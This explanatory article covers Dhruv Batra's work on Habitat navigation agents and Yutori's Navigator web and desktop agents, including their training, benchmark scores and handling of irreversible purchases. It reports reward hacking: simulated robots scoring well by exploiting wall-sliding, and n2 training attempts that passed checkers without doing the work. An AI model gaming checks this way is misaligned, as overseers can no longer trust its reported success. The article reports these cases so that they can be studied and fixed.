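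The study received an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2023, a leading machine learning conference, according to TWIML's *Building Maps and Spatial Awareness in Blind AI Agents with Dhruv Batra* (2023). It is good evidence that agents can develop maps without being designed to. Its explanation of why sighted agents navigate so well is weaker, because the researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps in the memory of an agent with a depth camera. They suspect that sight lets agents solve the problem in simpler ways.

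### When the simulator is wrong

All these results come from a simulator, and an agent trained in one can learn to exploit its errors. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether agents that did well in Habitat also did well on a robot. They set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room, scanned it in 3D, and ran nine agents in both the room and its simulated copy. The 405 real-world runs took about 40 hours.

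They then calculated the correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones. A value near 1 means agents that do better in simulation also do better in reality, and a value near 0 means simulated scores don't help in choosing between agents. For success rates, the correlation was only 0.18. In the simulator, nearly every agent succeeded almost every time, but on the robot their success rates varied widely.

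One cause was that a virtual robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas a real robot stops when it hits something. Habitat then measured the step as a straight line between its start and end, even if that line passed through the wall. The agents learned to use this to take shortcuts.

The researchers switched sliding off and ran the simulated tests again.

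| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for route score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

This is a large improvement, but it comes from nine agents in one room. Kadian and colleagues also chose the new setting from 22 combinations because it best matched those same robot runs, so the true improvement may be a little smaller.

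The finding is also relevant to DD-PPO, which had set its record in a 2019 challenge that allowed sliding. One of Kadian and colleagues' agents, trained with sliding on, scored 0.66 in the Gibson buildings when sliding was allowed and 0.35 when it was not. They concluded that the challenge's entrants would do worse on a real robot.

The problem also arises with robot arms and hands. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) applied the same measure to them. On an existing simulated benchmark, the correlation was −0.475, so systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. The correlation rose to 0.895 in simulations that closely copied the real set-up.

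### A robot that tidies up

Some skills did transfer. In *ASC* (Adaptive Skill Coordination), Yokoyama, Clegg and colleagues (2023) trained a controller entirely in Habitat and ran it on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot with an arm. The robot had to walk to a piece of furniture, find a named object there, pick it up, and put it down somewhere else.

ASC learns walking, picking and placing as separate skills, then adds a network that chooses which to use at each moment and can combine walking with reaching. Simply running the skills in order often fails when the robot switches from one to the next, for example because it has stopped where its arm can't reach the object. Another network takes over in situations that weren't in the separate skills' training.

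In a furnished apartment and a university laboratory, both new to the robot, ASC succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts, while running the skills in order succeeded in 44. The robot also coped when people got in its way or moved the object.

Yokoyama and colleagues gave the robot the approximate locations of the furniture, and Boston Dynamics' own software closed the gripper on the object. In the simulator, objects automatically attached to the gripper. The experiment therefore supports using simulation to teach a robot where to go and how to approach an object, but not how to grip it.

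Batra's team also contributed to the AI assistant for Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. Because the wearer does the moving, an assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees performs a task close to VQA. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Semafor that the company now had AI valuable enough to be the "first cornerstone" of such devices.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Both *Embodied Question Answering* and the first Habitat paper open with the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that intelligence emerges as an agent senses and acts in an environment. Freethink's *Does AI need a "body" to become truly intelligent?* gives a stronger version, that human-level intelligence can develop only in something that senses and moves through a *physical* environment. Akshara Rai, who worked with Batra on ASC, took that view in an article carried by Big Think, saying that "AI systems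 that lack a physical embodiment can never be truly intelligent." Systems without bodies have become far more capable since then, so her claim now depends heavily on what counts as "truly intelligent".

Batra's research doesn't depend on the stronger version. The blind agent was a cylinder in a computer program, and it still developed something like a map because it had to get somewhere. The Habitat paper, which he co-wrote, contrasts embodied AI with "internet AI", which finds patterns in images and text that people have already collected. An embodied agent has to decide where to look, plan ahead, and deal with the results of its actions. According to TWIML AI's biography, his long-term goal is agents that see, talk, act and reason, where reasoning means considering the long-term consequences of actions.

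In a May 2023 interview with TWIML, Batra discussed whether intelligence requires embodiment. He also talked about progress in language models, the need to use them cautiously and responsibly, and the importance of choosing the right training data.

That December, OODA Loop (2023) published two of his answers from another interview. He named two uses for generative AI in robotics. The first is to generate practice environments, such as video or 3D scenes that respond to a robot's actions, because real-world experience is scarce. He called these systems "learned simulators" and said "robotics research simply cannot scale without training and testing in simulation." The second is to have a robot predict what its sensors will pick up next and learn from its mistakes, which requires no human labels.

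Learned simulators could make practice much cheaper, but the wall-sliding result applies to them too. A simulator that generates convincing video can still get collisions wrong, and a robot that trains in it could learn to exploit the error.

Batra was also "bullish" on humanoid robots. He argued that a general-purpose robot will need a roughly human shape, perhaps with extra sensors or limbs, because people design buildings and tools for human bodies. In 2025, after he had left, Meta set up a research effort on humanoids. Heath (2025) reports in *Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'* that the effort could cost billions of dollars.

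Robots have since become more adaptable. Panellists at a discussion summarised by Stanford described some that can handle unfamiliar objects and recover from errors partway through a task, though they still considered manipulation one of the hardest problems in robotics. Progress can be hard to judge from demonstrations, and a speaker quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that viral videos of humanoids don't show how the robots were trained or whether they can work outside a controlled setting.

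## Why did he leave Meta, and what has Yutori built?

Parikh and Das left Meta on the same Tuesday in late March 2024, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Erik Meijer leaves Meta*. Batra left a couple of months later.

Parikh gave the clearest reason, telling Fortune's Sharon Goldman that large companies struggle to design something from scratch because their incentives tie them to existing products. She said she had seen a lot of this at Meta. Goldman's *Ex-Meta AI leaders debut an agent that scours the web for you* (2025) adds that the three friends had held weekly brainstorming dinners for years and had long talked about starting an AI agent company. Das said only that he was "excited to build something new", as Goldman (2024) reported in *The 'Meta AI mafia' brain drain continues*.

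Batra has not given a comparable reason of his own. On the podcast Chain of Thought in 2026, he recalled that the post announcing his departure described a future in which an AI assistant mediates every interaction with the digital and physical world. He also said FAIR is "not the same place anymore", but he was talking about its old mission of open research, not explaining why he left.

Two of the founders, Parikh and Das, had already built a product together. Caliper, launched in April 2019, gave recruiters short automated tests of applicants' practical AI skills. Product Hunt's *The makers behind Caliper* (2019) lists Parikh as co-founder and Das as a maker, but does not list Batra.

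In March 2025 Yutori announced $15 million in seed funding. Radical Ventures led the round, joined by Felicis and individual investors including Fei-Fei Li, Jeff Dean, Elad Gil and Sarah Guo. Yutori had not yet released a product, so the investors were mainly backing the team. Parikh and Das became co-chief executives.

The first one, Scouts, came out that June. A user describes something to watch for, and a group of agents checks websites and emails them when it appears. Das had a Scout tell him when a tennis court in a San Francisco park was free on Mondays at 7:30 a.m., then booked it himself. Batra called Scouts "an experiment" in how people would use agents. Yutori opened it to everyone in December 2025, when an average run used 76 agents and cost 35 cents, according to Yutori's *What's New* (2026).

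### Why the agents look at the screen

In *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs*, Batra (2026) puts the number of active websites at about 200 million and expects most of their owners never to build an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or actions from another in a fixed format. Many people expect agents to use the web through APIs, and Batra agrees for the most popular sites. He thinks it would be bizarre for an agent to click through a flight-search page when it could get the same fares from an aggregator's API.

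He gives everyday examples. One restaurant posts its menu as blurry pictures, so an agent looking for gluten-free dishes has no text to read. A supplier who wants to know which US school districts are buying laptops has to search thousands of sites, some of which have only scanned documents. Many shops show the delivery charge only after the customer has put the item in a basket and entered a postcode.

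The podcast's host, Conor Bronsdon, objected that coding agents could rewrite old websites, or that a few specialised agents could collect the sites' contents and offer them to other agents through an API. Batra replied that people and institutions would still be slow to adopt the changes, even if the programming were easy. Bronsdon's second suggestion is close to Batra's own prediction that software will send a request to hundreds of browsers, which will click through sites as a person would and return the answer in a structured format, as an API does.

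An agent without an API could still read the page's code instead of looking at the screen. Batra argues against relying on this because websites are made for people to look at, so what appears on screen is the best record of what the site means. Yutori's *The bitter lesson for web agents* gives two examples. When a browser first loads a basketball score page on nba.com, the code has an empty space for the score, which the browser fetches a moment later. An agent could wait for the score, but waiting does not help with the second example, a shop page that sells osmium cubes. A script greys out one cube's option because its stock is zero, but the finished menu code still lists that cube like any other. ChatGPT failed to see that the cube had sold out.

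Page code is also long, averaging 158,457 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads) in a sample Yutori took of 250 pages that Scouts had visited. At about 115 page interactions a day, one Scout would have to read some 18 million tokens. Filtering the code down to buttons and links shortens it, but a common filter missed a button for exporting citations because the site's programmers had not labelled it as a button.

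There is also a good case for using page code. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) argues that language models read page code well but are weaker at vision, and that resizing screenshots before a model receives them makes precise clicks impossible. The claim of impossibility has not held up, since several newer models choose where to click from screenshots alone. The efficiency argument has held up better, because code can list a hundred products at once, while an agent that only looks at the screen may have to open them one by one. Yutori concedes that page code can make some tasks more efficient.

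Yutori released Navigator n1.5 in May 2026. The model receives a screenshot and can click, type or scroll, but it can also write a short JavaScript program that reads or changes the page. For example, it can set a date a year ahead with code instead of clicking "next month" twelve times. It then checks the result in a new screenshot. In Yutori's demonstrations, using code cut one data-collection task from 22 steps to 5 and the time to complete a long form from two minutes to one.

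In another demonstration, n1.5 had to find which sizes of a Nike shoe were in stock. Its program checked all 17 sizes in one go, using the same visual signs a shopper would use: whether the page showed a size in grey or with a line through it.

### How Yutori trained Navigator n1

Yutori released n1, the first Navigator model, in November 2025. It worked from screenshots alone. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) describes how the company built the model from Qwen3-VL, an open model that could already read images and text.

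1. In mid-training, the model learned from a large collection of browsing sessions, including failed ones.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned only from clean, successful sessions. Mid-training had steadily improved its predictions of what a successful session would look like, but this did not reliably make it better at using websites until after the second stage.
3. In reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks on simulated and live websites and received rewards for success.

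For each task in the third stage, the model made 16 attempts. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below, so training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, so Yutori dropped tasks that were too easy or too hard. It also discounted rewards by 0.5% per step. An action gets credit of about 0.90 if success comes 20 steps later and about 0.82 if it comes 40 steps later, so training favors shorter routes. Reinforcement learning cut the average number of steps by 30%.

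A browsing attempt often takes more than five minutes, and some take much longer than others. DD-PPO, the Habitat training method, stopped slow workers early. Yutori ran attempts continuously on some GPUs while others updated the model, which made training three times as fast.

Live websites don't indicate whether an agent has done its task correctly, so Yutori gave the checking program information that the agent couldn't see. For example, if the task is to look for a table for two next Wednesday, on many sites the checker can read the chosen date and party size in the page's code or web address, while the agent has only the screenshot. Each checker only needs to work on one site, but the agent learns skills that it can use on others.

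Batra argues that this makes copies of websites largely unnecessary, and that a copy is often inaccurate because an outsider can't see how the original site's search or database works. Yutori's own results suggest that training on a copy can still work. During reinforcement learning, n1 practised on a simulated flight-search site and never on the real Google Flights, yet it improved by similar amounts on both. The result covers only one site, and Yutori had deliberately matched the tasks.

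Microsoft relied more heavily on copies of websites for Fara1.5, a rival family of browser models. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built six working imitations of services such as email and calendars, partly because an agent can't safely practise sending messages or buying things on real ones. In a separate test, they trained a model on copies of four well-known sites. It completed 83.4% of tasks on the live versions, compared with 73.4% for a model that had practised a little on other sites.

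### The browser scores

The main test for these models is Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. People or an AI judge can decide whether an agent succeeded, and the two methods can give very different scores.

| Model | Judged by people | Judged automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | – |
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
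| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |
| Fara1.5-27B | – | 72.3% |
| Fara1.5-9B | – | 63.4% |

The choice of judge also changes the ranking. Claude 4.5 comes last among the models judged by people, but it ranks ahead of Operator and Gemini 2.5 under the automatic judge. Microsoft's larger model should therefore be compared with n1's automatic score of 64.7%, which it beats by nearly eight points, rather than n1's human-judged score of 78.7%. The table has no automatic score for n1.5, so we can't tell from it whether n1.5 beats Fara1.5. Microsoft also advertises a score above 90% for Fara1.5-27B on the same benchmark, and a different scoring method may explain the gap.

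Halluminate, which also worked with Yutori on another benchmark, provided the human scores for n1. The n1.5 result has better support because the Ohio State University group that created the benchmark checked it with the evaluation company Careerflow. The group raised the score from Yutori's own count of 94.5% to 97.3%, or all but eight of the 300 tasks. Batra said researchers should retire the benchmark and build a harder one.

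OpenAI reports 92.8% for GPT-5.4, according to Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026), but has not disclosed its scoring method. Microsoft got 83.4% from the same model with the automatic judge, although Microsoft had banned some shortcuts that its own smaller models could not have learned.

Yutori also runs its own benchmark, Navi-Bench, which uses checkers like those in n1's training. In March 2026 n1 scored 91% on the original version, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 88%, according to Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1* (2026). After the company added new sites, n1 scored 72% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.5%, which suggests that n1's training suited the original five sites particularly well. The newer n1.5 scored 88%, against 80.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 75% for GPT-5.5.

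Batra says n1.5's lead in accuracy over the last two is within statistical noise, and he puts more weight on speed and price. He says a typical browser task costs about 80 cents with n1.5 and $2.30 with a larger rival. A smaller model is cheaper to run, which matters because an agent that looks at the screen again after every action runs its model dozens of times per task.

### From the browser to the whole computer

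Navigator n2, released in August 2026, is the newest model in the series. It can operate a Linux, macOS or Windows desktop, whereas n1 and n1.5 specialised in browsers. It can also use the command line, so it can rename 100 photographs with one command instead of clicking on each.

Yutori used earlier agents to help create n2's training tasks. The agents explored programs to learn what was possible in them, then attempted draft tasks so that the researchers could find faults in the checkers. Some attempts passed a checker without doing the work properly, much as the virtual robots in Habitat had scored well by sliding along walls. Yutori fixed the faults and repeated the process, producing more than 10,000 tasks in two months.

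On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks on a computer, n2 earned a partial score of 65.2% at $1.46 per task. A partial score gives credit for unfinished work, so it is not the percentage of tasks completed. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) lists scores of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, 66.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer versions of the Claude and GPT models that Yutori compared with n1.5 in May.

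The difference in price is much larger than the difference in score. According to Crusoe (2026), which supplies Yutori's computing, leading models cost about $13 to more than $40 per task on this benchmark. Batra said an agent that charged $50 to process an invoice would be "dead on arrival." Crusoe says Yutori has a staff of 14.

### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 30 steps without a mistake only about 74% of the time. When Yutori announced its funding, Batra said that on the web "mistakes are inevitable and the key agentic skill is resilience" (Yutori, 2025).

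An agent that opens the wrong page can go back, but resilience helps less once it has bought the wrong thing. Yutori gives an example from n1's training in which the task required the fastest delivery. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly treated this option as already selected and clicked "Place your order". After reinforcement learning, it checked first and chose the right delivery slot. This is an improvement, but the model checked its own work and did not ask the user.

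The question matters more now that Yutori's products can act as well as monitor. Since April 2026, users have been able to log Scouts in to private accounts, where the agents can book, buy and reply to messages. Later that month Yutori launched Delegate, which it advertises with the words "no babysitting needed". Delegate does office work such as drafting replies, filling in forms and updating customer records.

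In 2025 Parikh described a food-ordering agent that would show the user a few options to "review and confirm". Yutori's release notes don't describe a confirmation step before a purchase, though the products may have one. The notes also contain no rule for when an agent must stop and ask.

Microsoft has published such a rule for Fara1.5. Microsoft's earlier model always stopped before an irreversible step, such as paying or submitting a form. Fara1.5 can take that step if the user has given permission, and must ask for any missing personal details or choices.

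| What the user has provided | What Fara1.5 should do |
|---|---|
| A request to book a flight, with no details or permission to buy | Ask for the details, fill them in, then ask before submitting |
| All the details, but no permission to submit | Fill in every page, then ask |
| Permission to submit, but not all the details | Ask for the missing details, then submit |
| All the details and permission to submit | Submit without pausing |

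Awadallah and colleagues dropped training examples in which the agent should have consulted the user but didn't. This is good evidence that they wanted the model to consult users, but it doesn't show how often the finished model does so when it should.

Yutori tests how its models handle risky actions on Westworld, a set of simulated shopping and travel sites where a wrong order costs nothing. Its n1.5 model succeeded 93% of the time. The score doesn't distinguish between an agent that gave up and one that bought the wrong item, a difference that would matter a great deal to a customer.

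### Risk, regulation and pace

Batra has said little in public about AI risk since leaving Meta. He addressed it most directly on Chain of Thought, when asked about American and Chinese open models. He described himself as optimistic about technology and not someone who "thrives on fear mongering". He said "Security through obscurity has never been a good strategy" and urged scepticism when people bring concerns about the future into decisions about sharing knowledge.

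Batra has a commercial interest in open models as well as a long record of open research. He said that strong open models make a certain kind of start-up possible, because training a model from scratch costs too much, and n1 itself started from a Chinese open model. Bronsdon then accused some leading AI companies of seeking regulations that would protect them from competitors. In that conversation, Batra did not address the accusation, endorse or oppose a particular law, or discuss whether advanced AI could escape human control.

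He was more specific about privacy. He would like smart glasses to notice when the wearer throws away an empty milk carton and order more milk. He also imagined glasses that identify each person the wearer meets, which he called "perhaps a bit dystopian".

Batra rejects the view that computer-use models have improved slowly, and points to rising scores on Online-Mind2Web. But he calls it "a fantasy" that institutions will rebuild thirty years of web infrastructure for agents within ten years. He also expects digital agents to advance before robots do, because software, unlike a building, can be copied instantly. He said demand for computing had grown so fast that Yutori was paying more for the same type of chip than it had a year earlier. He expects this to push companies towards smaller, specialised models, the kind Yutori sells.
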